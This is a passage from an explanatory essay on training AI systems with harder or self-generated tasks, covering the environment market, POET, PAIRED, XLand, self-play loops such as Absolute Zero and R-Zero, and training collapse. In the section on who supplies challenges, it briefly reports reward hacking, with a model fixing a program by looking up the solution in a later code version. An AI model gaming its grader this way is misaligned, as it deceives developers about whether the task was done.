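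Usable harder instances eventually run out too. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a contest problem about changing the signs of numbers in a list has 23 difficulty levels and a maximum of 318 numbers. They set such maximums according to how much text the model can take in and how long the checking program may run. *RLVE* sets no maximum level, but the model still has to fit its answer into a limited number of tokens. Once answers reach that limit, progress on longer lists would require a higher limit or a method that uses less text, even though the generator can still produce harder problems.

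### The market in harder problems

AI companies pay large sums for training environments. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from AI laboratories and environment startups for the research institute Epoch AI. They describe environments as simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a folder of code, where a model does tasks and a grader scores the results.

Most interviewees who discussed prices put a single task at $200 to $2,000, with rare cases reaching $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

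Buyers care about how often their model succeeds at a task. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a 2% success rate, a group of 16 rollouts has a 28% chance of containing at least one success, compared with 73% for 64 rollouts and 92% for 128. If the model never succeeds, the task might be impossible, unless a person has solved it.

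One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since some that look impossible become learnable as the model improves. Developers might then drop a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. The task would still provide a training signal at that point, because almost every group of 16 rollouts would contain both successes and failures, but dropping it makes sense if a harder task would improve the model more for the same computation. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computation per task, so a poor task can waste more money than it cost to buy.

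Companies are also buying more varied tasks. Mathematics and coding came first, but demand is growing for office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder said mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities.

This spending shows that developers expect new and harder tasks to improve their models. It is weaker evidence about narrow systems, because these companies want models that can do many kinds of work.

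People still do much of the work of supplying challenges. Zeng and colleagues built all their environments by hand after finding that leading language models could not reliably produce good ones without help. SCALER automated the process, but it started from contest problems that people had written and solved. Commercial environments need repeated checks because models find ways to get a high score without doing the task. In one example, a model supposed to fix a program could look up the solution in a later version of the code. Several interviewees said maintaining quality was the hardest part of expanding production, and one founder said this was what limited the company's revenue.

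## Does a steady supply of new tasks keep agents improving?

RLVE and SCALER raise the difficulty along scales set in advance, such as the length of a list. Some researchers instead let the training process invent new tasks as it runs, hoping that it will keep producing them and that agents will keep learning. They call this process open-ended.

### What counts as open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give the term an exact meaning. A system turns out a series of products, such as research papers or successive versions of a Go program, and an observer tries to predict the later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting product $T$ after seeing the first $t$ products. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both novel and learnable:

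$$\text{Novel:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{Learnable:}\quad \forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Suppose a student has read a laboratory's first 10 papers and tries to predict what later ones contain. Her prediction error is 3 for paper 11, 6 for paper 20 and 8 for paper 30. The papers are novel to her if there is always a more surprising one further ahead. They are also learnable if reading more of them keeps reducing her error, as when papers 11 to 20 cut her error for paper 30 from 8 to 5. Random static on a television is not novel in this sense, because a viewer soon learns its statistical pattern and then sees nothing new.

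Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on fixed data must eventually fail in the same way. Since the model learned the data, the data contains learnable patterns. An observer who can model the same data will in time learn those patterns too, leaving only random variation. A person with a limited memory may never learn all the patterns in something as broad as Wikipedia, but would learn those in articles on one narrow subject much sooner. The argument also does not hold if developers keep retraining the model on new data.

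However, a program can generate new data on a fixed task by playing against itself. Hughes and colleagues classify AlphaGo, a self-play program, as open-ended but narrow. Human experts can learn from its new moves, yet later versions still beat experts who have done so. No version would be novel to an observer who already knew perfect play.

The definition also does not measure skill. A sorting model that halves its error rate every week is improving, but anyone who has plotted its progress can predict next week's result. A system can also keep surprising people and still have gaps in its skill, as the attacks on superhuman Go programs showed. Whether new tasks make an agent better at an old one therefore needs to be tested separately.

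### Obstacle courses that multiply

Some of the most informative experiments use a simulated two-legged walker on a two-dimensional obstacle course. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), the walker earns points for moving forward and loses points for tilting and for using a lot of force. If it falls, it loses 100 points and the attempt ends. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

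POET starts with flat ground and an untrained agent, then repeats four steps:

1. When an agent scores at least 200 on its course, POET makes randomly altered copies of the course, for example with higher stumps or wider gaps.
2. It tests an existing agent on each copy and discards the copy if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it favours courses that differ most from earlier ones.
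3. Every remaining course has its own agent, which trains only there. The learning rule tries 512 slightly different versions of the agent's network and shifts the weights towards the versions that score best.
4. At regular intervals, POET tries the agents on each other's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the resident one, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

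POET keeps up to 20 courses active and retires the oldest to make room for new ones. A run took about 10 days on 256 processor cores.

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) introduced a successor that can generate far more kinds of terrain. The first version could only adjust a few numbers, such as stump height and gap width. The successor uses a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Random changes can add parts to this network, so the terrain can become increasingly intricate.

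Such terrain has no list of stump heights to compare, so Enhanced POET checks whether a course is a new kind by running all current and past agents on it and ranking them by score. The course counts as novel if it puts them in an unfamiliar order. For instance, an agent that walks with one leg raised may come last on flat ground because it wastes energy, but first on a course full of stumps.

The team also made it harder for an agent from another course to replace the current agent. The new agent now has to beat the best of the current agent's last five scores, both before and after a training step. The share of transfer attempts that ended in a replacement fell from about 50% to 22%, which suggests that many earlier replacements were due to lucky scores. POET still solved equally hard courses, with about 20% less computation.

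### Hard courses reached by a detour

To find out whether the other courses were necessary, the 2019 team took three hard courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new agents directly on each, using the same learning rule and five attempts per course. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, while POET's agents scored above 230 on each. The directly trained agents typically walked up to a difficult obstacle and stopped, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

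Unlike this comparison, the 2020 experiment matched the computation. The team picked 15 courses from early, middle and late stages of five Enhanced POET runs. For each course, they gave direct training as many simulation steps as POET had spent on it, including steps spent on the courses it descended from and on attempted transfers. They tried direct training with both POET's learning rule and PPO, whose settings they had tuned on three of the courses. Direct training solved early courses but none of the late ones.

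The 2019 team also tested a curriculum that starts with flat ground and changes the terrain towards its final shape in steps of 2%, moving on whenever the agent scores well enough. This too failed on the late courses, so matching difficulty to skill was not enough when the curriculum led straight towards the target. POET's agents had practised on courses that nobody would have chosen as preparation, and had moved between them. When the team switched off these transfers, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category.

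The comparison favours POET somewhat, because the team chose only courses that POET had already solved. POET also cannot target a particular course, so a developer who needs one solved might wait a long time. But these results are some of the best evidence that a narrow system can need other tasks to improve. A walker judged on a single course is a narrow system, and after more practice on that course it still stopped in front of the first big gap.

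These results do not show that the agent needed *harder* tasks. For an agent that always fails on its only course, almost any other course is easier. The successful agents usually moved on to harder courses, but their early courses were much easier than the target.

### Back on flat ground

The 2019 experiments include a more direct example of a system that had stalled on a task it could already do. The first agent learned to cross flat ground on its knees, although walking upright would have been faster. At iteration 400, POET created a course with small stumps and placed a copy of the kneeling agent on it. The copy kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump.

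At iteration 1,175, POET moved this agent back to the flat course, where it kept training and developed a faster walk that wasted less energy. After 3,000 iterations it scored 349. When the team trained the kneeling agent on flat ground alone for 3,000 iterations, it kept its kneeling gait and scored 309, about 11% less.

Here, practice on a harder task clearly raised the agent's skill at the original one. The agent could still have improved on the unchanged flat course, but small changes to its kneeling gait did not lead to an upright one. The stumps on the harder course made kneeling a bad strategy, so the agent had to find another.

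This episode shows that a harder task can get a stalled system improving again, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether the agent could have done so without the stumps. Restarting from different random weights, or making larger random changes to its network, might also have produced an upright walker. They also picked the episode as an interesting example and do not say how often such a return led to a comparable gain.

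### Choosing tasks by regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points suit this walker, but another task would need different ones. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, propose a more general rule. The designer leaves some features of a task open, such as the position of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm fills them in to suit the agent. It looks for high regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. For a maze $\theta$, an agent $\pi$ and the best possible agent $\pi^*$, this is

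$$\text{regret}_\theta(\pi) = U_\theta(\pi^*) - U_\theta(\pi),$$

where $U_\theta$ is the score in that maze. Suppose the algorithm can choose between three mazes:

| Maze | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Winding corridors | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Goal behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An algorithm that looked for the agent's lowest score would choose the impossible maze, where the agent can't learn anything. An algorithm that looks for the highest regret chooses the corridors instead. Once the agent scores 0.75 there, the regret falls to 0.05, and the algorithm has to find another maze.

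In practice, nobody knows the best possible score, so the team's method, PAIRED, trains a second agent and estimates regret as that agent's best score over several attempts minus the first agent's average. A third network, which designs the mazes, is rewarded when this gap is large, as is the second agent, while the first agent learns to close it. If a maze is impossible, both agents score zero, so the designer gets no reward.

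The estimate is also zero if a maze is solvable but neither agent can solve it, so the designer has no reason to choose it. This resembles the blind spot that two copies of a Go program share. The estimate can also be too high. Jiang (2023) reports in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that PAIRED often produced simple tracks in a car-racing game because they happened to favour the second agent. Keeping the most challenging of many random tracks gave results closer to human-designed tracks.

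PAIRED's agents did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random mazes or against a designer that only tried to make them fail. This is evidence of wider competence, since the test used new mazes rather than one on which the agent had stalled. Regret cannot keep learning going forever, because an agent that plays perfectly in every maze the designer can build has zero regret.

### XLand and AdA

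Researchers at DeepMind used an adaptive supply of tasks on a much larger scale in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021). The tasks come from XLand, a three-dimensional simulated world. Each task combines a landscape, a set of other players and a goal for each player. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to see an opponent without being seen. An agent earns a point for every time step in which its goal is met, and a game lasts 900 steps.

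The agents trained on about 700,000 different games. The program that generated the tasks kept adjusting them to the agents' performance. Each generation started by imitating the previous one, and also played against earlier agents. The final agent scored in every held-out task that people could solve, including versions of capture the flag, which was not in its training games. This is a modest standard, since one successful time step earns a point.

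Stooke and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on a fixed mix of tasks did not produce an agent that could cope with a huge range of games. This is only weak evidence about whether a system trained on one game would have stopped improving at that game. As with RLVE's larger sets of environments, variety helped with unfamiliar tasks.

Their fine-tuning experiment is closer to the case of a narrow system. The trained agent practised a single new task for 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes on the team's hardware. Its score often rose a lot, whereas agents that started from scratch on the same task often failed completely. Like the walker experiments, this suggests that skills from other tasks can make a task learnable. It does not show that varied tasks are a better use of computation, because the experienced agent had far more total practice.

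XLand's successor had 25 billion possible task variants. In 2023, Bauer and colleagues used it to train AdA, an agent that adapts to new tasks within a few attempts. Their training also favoured tasks the agent could still learn from. Yet Hughes and colleagues report that the novelty of AdA's abilities began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's network, because increasing either let AdA handle a wider range of tasks. Kinetix's standard set-up also stalled despite a constant supply of new tasks.

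### Language models as task-setters

More recent systems use language models to pick or create the next task. In OMNI-EPIC (Faldor and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes new environments as program code. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) points out that this works only with simulators in which the model can program new environments. The paper's method, VIP, chooses from a fixed list instead. A model processes video of the agents playing the strategy game StarCraft and recommends the next battle for them to practise.

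The VIP paper argues that a video can reveal progress that a score does not. In one example, a team of agents gained a clear advantage in numbers but then acted erratically and lost to a single enemy. VIP kept the team on the same battle, and with more practice its win rate rose from 0% to about 80%.

Each VIP curriculum consisted of 16 tasks with 10 million steps of practice on each. The agents then practised for another 10 million steps on a battle that they had not seen before. The table shows their final win rates in three such battles, where Stalkers and Zealots are types of soldier:

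| Earlier training | 10 marines against 11 | 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| Random tasks | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| Tasks chosen without video | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Tasks chosen with video (VIP) | 53% | 84% | 76% |

The differences in the first battle are well within the margin of error, but the results of the other two suggest that the right earlier tasks can help a lot. Two methods chose tasks by estimating how much the agents could still learn, a measure related to regret. Agents trained with these methods did worse than agents with no earlier training.

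However, VIP's agents had 17 times as much practice as those without earlier training. Pantè and colleagues also found that direct training with the best known settings for each battle beat VIP in two of the three battles and about matched it in the third. Finding those settings took a search through some 1,700 combinations, which used about 100 times as many steps per battle as VIP's whole curriculum. Training on other tasks was therefore an efficient way to reach a good result but not a necessary one, since well-chosen settings, a form of outside redesign, worked at least as well.

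The team also returned agents to battles they had fought earlier in the curriculum. With three Stalkers against three Zealots, VIP's agents reached a win rate of 100%, compared with 67% for agents trained only on that battle. But VIP's agents had practised this battle both during the curriculum and afterwards, so it is unclear how much of their lead came from the other tasks.

### When the task generator runs out

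A program that invents tasks can itself plateau. The Enhanced POET paper measured this by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any agent so far and that the system later solved. With the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations because the program could build only a few kinds of obstacle and had gradually used up the useful combinations. Hide-and-seek has a similar limit because it has only a few kinds of object.

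With Enhanced POET, the count was still rising after 60,000 iterations, although a little more slowly after the first 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to learn. They expect the count to flatten once no new terrain is left that the walker could physically cross. Engineers, not the system itself, got the original POET past its plateau by adding a richer way to generate terrain, the new measure of novelty and the stricter rule for transfers.

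The count can also rise without any one agent continuing to improve. When the team tested agents from the first 80 courses of a run on all 80, most did well only on their own course and a few others. Later agents often failed on courses that earlier agents had solved. Enhanced POET kept producing new specialists, each with a small network of two 40-unit hidden layers. For someone who wants a better walker on one course, most of these specialists are useful only if their skills transfer to it.

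## Can a system write its own harder problems?

POET made new courses by changing old ones at random and testing the results. A language model can write a new problem directly, since problems and solutions are both text. Several teams have trained models this way, without a collection of human-written problems. One copy of the model proposes problems, another tries to solve them, and a verifier or a substitute for one marks the answers. This lets a system supply its own harder challenges without self-modification, because a fixed learning rule updates the weights of both copies.

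### A proposer, a solver and a checker

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one language model for both roles and the programming language Python as the verifier. Each problem starts from a program, an input and the output that the program produces. Suppose the program adds up the squares of a list, the input is [1, 2, 3] and the output is 14. The model can face three kinds of problem:

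- It gets the program and the input, and has to predict the output.
- It gets the program and the output, and has to find an input that produces it. Here [3, 2, 1] is also right.
- It gets some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program. Pairs it has not seen test the result.

Training starts with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. In each round, the model looks at a few of its earlier problems and writes different ones. Python runs the program in each new problem and rejects the problem if the program fails, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs. The model then attempts the remaining problems, Python marks the answers, and the learning rule updates the model on both writing and solving problems.

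The proposer needs a reward that steers it away from problems that are trivial or impossible. If the solver gets a share $s$ of its attempts right, the proposer earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1.\end{cases}$$

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without a code runner. They trained two separate copies of a model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. Since nobody supplies the right answers, the solver answers each question ten times, and the method treats the most common answer as correct. If a share $\hat p$ of the answers agrees with it, the challenger earns

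$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

The two rules favour different problems:

| Share of answers marked right | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero gives the highest reward to problems that the solver rarely gets right. R-Zero gives the highest reward when half of the solver's answers agree, which is also where comparing its attempts gives the strongest learning signal. R-Zero cannot safely favor lower agreement, because ten different answers may only mean that the question makes no sense.

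R-Zero also lowers the reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch. If a fifth of the questions in a batch are near-copies of one another, each loses 0.2. After this training, the challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains only on those where 3 to 7 of its 10 answers agree. The next round then begins with the improved solver.

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar loop to models that call software tools, for example to book a flight. The proposer earns the full difficulty reward when the solver's estimated success rate is anywhere in a band around 50%, because an estimate from a few attempts is noisy. If the solver gets a problem right exactly half the time, an estimate from ten attempts falls outside 40% to 60% about a third of the time.

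A problem can also be solved about half the time without being useful. If a question asks the solver to guess the result of a coin toss, about half of the solver's answers will agree, and R-Zero's formula will give the question a nearly perfect score. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) raises the related objection that, for models learning to use tools with images, the solver's uncertainty does not show whether a problem requires a tool or whether solving it would improve the model's tool use.

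### What the loops gained

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on programming and mathematics benchmarks that people had written. The table shows the average of the two subjects:

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
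| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people. Much of its gain came in mathematics, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although it had practised only on programs. But curated problems can still work better for a narrow system judged only on mathematics. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters averaged 41.6 in mathematics after training on 57,000 curated problems and 38.4 after training with Absolute Zero.

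R-Zero ran in separate rounds, which makes it easier to see when the gains came. The *R-Zero* project page lists these averages on mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen3 models:

| Version | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.58 | 49.18 |
| Trained on questions from an untrained challenger | 44.36 | 51.87 |
| R-Zero, round 1 | 48.06 | 53.39 |
| R-Zero, round 2 | 48.44 | 53.84 |
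| R-Zero, round 3 | 49.07 | 54.69 |

The smaller model gained 6.49 points in total, 5.48 of them in the first round. The larger model made about three quarters of its gain in that round. Training the challenger to find suitable questions clearly helped the smaller model. For the larger one, questions from a challenger without that training already produced 2.69 of the 4.21 points gained in round 1. So the loop improved both models, but adapting the challenger to a better solver, which is supposed to keep the loop going, added little after the first round.

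Tool-R0 improved its starting model's score by 92.5% in relative terms. Acikgoz and colleagues found that the two roles needed separate weights, because they otherwise interfered with each other's learning. Absolute Zero improved with shared weights, so the need for separate weights may depend on the task.

### Three conditions for a closed system

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks how far a system can improve if nothing new enters it from outside. An observer judges the system's performance, but the system cannot use that judgement to learn. It has to rely on its own internal substitute, such as a verifier or a reward formula. Schaul argues that such a system can master any skill if three conditions hold:

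1. **Feedback.** The internal score has to carry enough information to learn from, and it has to keep matching what the observer cares about.
2. **Coverage.** The system's experience has to stay broad enough to include everything on which the observer will judge it.
3. **Scale.** The system needs enough capacity, memory and computation.

He illustrates them with an imaginary agent that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The agent writes proofs, and a proof checker tests them. The agent earns a point for each new proof of a statement on a given list, and it can also write lemmas (smaller results that help prove larger ones) and store them for later. The checker supplies reliable feedback, but whether the agent thinks of the right lemmas depends on coverage.

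Schaul's paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and its conditions are hard to test because nobody has defined how broad "broad enough" is. The conditions still help identify why a loop fails. A loop with bad feedback needs a better verifier, and one with poor coverage needs different problems. More computation may not fix either failure.

### Feedback that confirms mistakes

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 may take many tries, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a system can judge answers and how well it can produce them. A system that judges answers better than it produces them can improve by learning from the ones it judges to be right.

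A majority vote can create such a gap without outside help, though only a limited one. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer half the time and scatters its mistakes over many wrong answers. On the other 30, a misconception leads it to the same wrong answer half the time, and it gives the right answer 30% of the time. If it attempts each question once, it gets 44 right on average. If it attempts each question enough times and takes the most common answer, it gets 70 right.

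Training towards the vote can therefore raise the score from 44 to 70, where the gap closes. On the remaining 30 questions, the learning rule makes the wrong answer more likely, and the occasional right answers disappear. A code runner or an answer key would instead mark the 30% of answers to these questions that are right as correct. Almost every group of 16 rollouts would then contain both successes and failures, so the score could rise past 70.

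*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested this mechanism by training models with GRPO on majority-vote labels. Performance improved at first, then fell rapidly. The share of correct labels had been shrinking before the fall, as wrong answers won more votes and training reinforced them. When the researchers left out the questions with wrong labels, performance stayed stable.

This is fairly direct evidence that the wrong labels caused the collapse, although leaving them out also removed many of the questions on which the model did worst. The result helps explain the collapse more than it helps prevent it, because finding the wrong labels requires knowing the right answers.

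R-Zero's rules increase the risk of bad labels. The challenger gets the highest reward for questions on which only half of the solver's answers agree, and the vote is less reliable on those than on easy questions. The filter limits the damage by removing questions with very little agreement. When Huang and colleagues switched it off, the 4-billion-parameter model's average fell from 49.07 to 47.35 in mathematics and from 31.15 to 26.69 in general reasoning, where it had scored 26.34 before training. But the filter also removes easy questions, so bad labels may not be the only cause of the drop.

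Absolute Zero avoids this failure by using Python to check answers. If the solver predicts the wrong output on every attempt, it gets no reward, however consistent its answers are. Tool-R0 is only partly protected. A program confirms that the requested tool exists and that the call contains the required details, but the proposer also writes the answer key. The method compares this key with the solver's answers and drops problems on which they don't consistently agree. If the proposer and solver misinterpret a user's request in the same way, a wrong answer could still pass every check.

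Chen and colleagues survey 1,250 papers and rank types of feedback by strength, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. They observe that stronger feedback goes with stronger self-improvement. Models may also improve more easily in subjects with formal verifiers for other reasons, so the ranking alone does not prove that the verifier makes the difference. The experiment with wrong labels is better evidence that it does.

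### Problems that stop being new

A loop with correct feedback can still run out of useful problems, because language models tend to write the kinds of problem that come most naturally to them. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked models to write 1,000 tasks and estimated how many distinct kinds the tasks covered. Without examples, the estimate was 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11.1 for GPT-5.5, compared with 20.0 for a pool of 175 tasks from an earlier project. With the whole pool as a guide, the estimate for the new tasks rose to 29.1.

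R-Zero penalizes similar questions to address this weakness, and in mathematics this penalty mattered more than the filter. Without the penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.76 instead of 49.07, losing about half of its total gain.

The penalty compares questions only within one batch, so it cannot stop a later round from repeating an earlier one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on the 4-billion-parameter model and measured how much each round added. They trained a small language model on the questions and answers of one round, then tested how well it could predict the text of the next. Let $\bar\ell(D)$ be its average prediction error on the text $D$. For round $t$, the small model has learned from $D_{t-1}$, and the "learnable information gain" is

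$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1}).$$

If the small model has an average error of 0.60 on the old text and 0.75 on the new, the gain is 0.15. If the errors are the same, the gain is zero.

In the 15-round run, $C_t$ reached zero in round 3. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked in round 4, stayed near that level for a while and began to decline in round 9. Wang and colleagues conclude that the later updates only trained the model on what it already produced confidently. They report the same pattern for five other methods. Their remedy gives more weight to unfamiliar samples and stops training once $C_t$ has stayed below a tenth of its initial value for two rounds. Stopping prevents the decline but doesn't give the system anything new to learn.

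The measure is less direct than its name suggests. If the small model fits the old text perfectly, the formula becomes

$$C_t = \mathrm{KL}(D_t \,\|\, D_{t-1}) + H(D_t) - H(D_{t-1}),$$

where the first term measures how much the two rounds differ and $H$ measures how varied each one is. Suppose round 1 contains four kinds of problem in equal numbers, all equally hard to predict, and round 2 contains only two of them. The difference between the rounds adds $\log 2$, the loss of variety subtracts $\log 2$, and $C_t$ is zero. So a value of zero can mean that the new round repeats the old one or that it has become narrower. The measure also tracks unfamiliar text rather than useful text, and wrong solutions in a new style would raise it.

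Even so, $C_t$ gave an earlier warning than the alternatives. Two common measures of varied wording fluctuated throughout the run without signalling the decline. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the model just repeated the same phrases. Wrong labels may also have contributed to the decline, since R-Zero still relied on its majority vote.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) attributes the failures of similar loops to drift and a loss of diversity, and adds a small amount of human data. The proposer is given a few human-written problems, and the solver trains on a mixture of human and synthetic ones, so the system is no longer closed. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 3.0 points higher with this method than with R-Zero. The human problems came with answers, so they probably improved feedback as well as coverage, and the gain cannot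 be credited to variety alone.

### Collapse with a working checker

A system can lose variety in its answers as well as its problems. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) trained models on a fixed set of programming problems. A program marked each solution right or wrong, and the models learned from those marks through REINFORCE, an older and simpler method than GRPO. In one 200-step run, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero.

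Nobody had changed the problems or the scoring. Lin argues that training first strengthens useful behaviors, then concentrates on a few brittle patterns that were rewarded. The model loses the variety it would need to find other solutions, along with much of its general programming ability. Penalties for moving too far from the earlier weights did not prevent the collapse.

The 200-step run was a single trial, so Lin also ran series of ten training periods with 20 steps each, and repeated them. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's average success rate at the end of the series:

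| Training method | Repeats | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Not listed in the summary | 11.8% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 3 | 22.2% |
| GRPO | 5 | 20.7% |
| GRPO with early stopping | 3 | 17.0% |

The averages for early stopping are uncertain because one of the three GRPO runs collapsed in its last period. Within a typical period, both learning rules lost about 17 percentage points between their best and final steps. GRPO did better because it kept more of its progress from one period to the next.

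The experiment shows that a correct checker is not enough, but it does not show that a proposer would have failed, because these problems were not self-written. The collapse also isn't inevitable, since the longest ScaleRL run, also on fixed problems, levelled off instead. The learning rule and its settings probably explain much of the difference.

### Does a larger model last longer?

Scale, the third of Schaul's conditions, appears to delay the decline. Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero with models of several sizes. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round, and the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds. All the models eventually got worse. In Absolute Zero, the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off on tests similar to its training problems, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving past 200 training steps.

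The evidence is mixed. Yu and colleagues repeatedly trained two mathematics models on answers the models had labelled themselves. By the third round, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds helped both models little or made them worse. The method reused existing problems instead of generating new ones, so accumulated label errors may have mattered more than model size.

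The effects of model size and feedback quality are also hard to separate in R-Zero. A larger solver usually makes fewer mistakes, so the majority votes used as its training labels are more reliable. It may keep improving for longer because of these better labels rather than because it has more room for new skills.

### Variants of a problem that resists

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is an example of training on self-made problems with a reliable checker and a clear target. Thomas Hubert and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2025. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. It first trained on a large collection of mathematics problems that a language model had translated into Lean.

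For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again on variants of the problem it has to solve. A language model writes many of these variants, such as special cases and more general versions. AlphaProof tries to prove them, Lean checks the attempts, and the learning rule updates the network. Learning from the variants it can prove may help AlphaProof solve the original problem.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for top school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the contest. It needed days of computation, far longer than the students had.

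Lean meets the feedback condition because a wrong proof gets no reward, even if it is popular. The coverage condition is easier to meet when the variants target one problem, because the system needs only the skills for that problem. But AlphaProof was not a closed system, because people had written the original problems and a separate language model supplied the variants.

Many useful variants are also easier than the target, like the early courses for POET's walkers. Adding these variants can help a system make progress on the target without changing the target itself.

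### Sharper or more able?

Critics argue that this kind of training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts looks incapable if it gets one try, but it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 tries. If training raises the rate to 90%, the score on one attempt jumps even though the model could already solve the problem occasionally before training.

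Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their starting versions on a single attempt, but with enough attempts, the starting versions often solved more of the problems. Training had made some rare solutions common and lost others. Lin's results fit this view, since the gains on the training problems did not carry over to a harder set. R-Zero's large first-round gain and smaller later ones would also be expected if the model quickly learned to use existing skills more reliably.

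*ProRL*, also from 2025, provides evidence on the other side. Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and on more varied problems. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed every sampled attempt. No finite number of failures proves that the starting model could never find a solution, but if solutions are rare enough, the difference has no practical importance. Both studies used existing problems with reliable scoring, so neither directly tests a system that writes its own problems.

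Self-play at Go started from random moves and ended above human level, so reinforcement learning can build usable abilities that a system did not have before. The two views also conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a proof needs three steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it finds the whole proof on one attempt in 1,000. If practice on simpler problems raises each step to 90%, the model finds the proof 73% of the time. The model could already get each step right some of the time, but for any practical number of attempts, finding the complete proof is a new ability.

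## Can a system improve on an unchanged task by rewriting itself?

A self-modifying system can change its own tools, prompts or rules while its tasks stay the same, unlike a model that writes its own problems, which gets new challenges but keeps the same learning rule. Researchers were already trying self-modification in the late 1970s, after a program that made discoveries in mathematics had stopped making new ones.

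### AM and EURISKO

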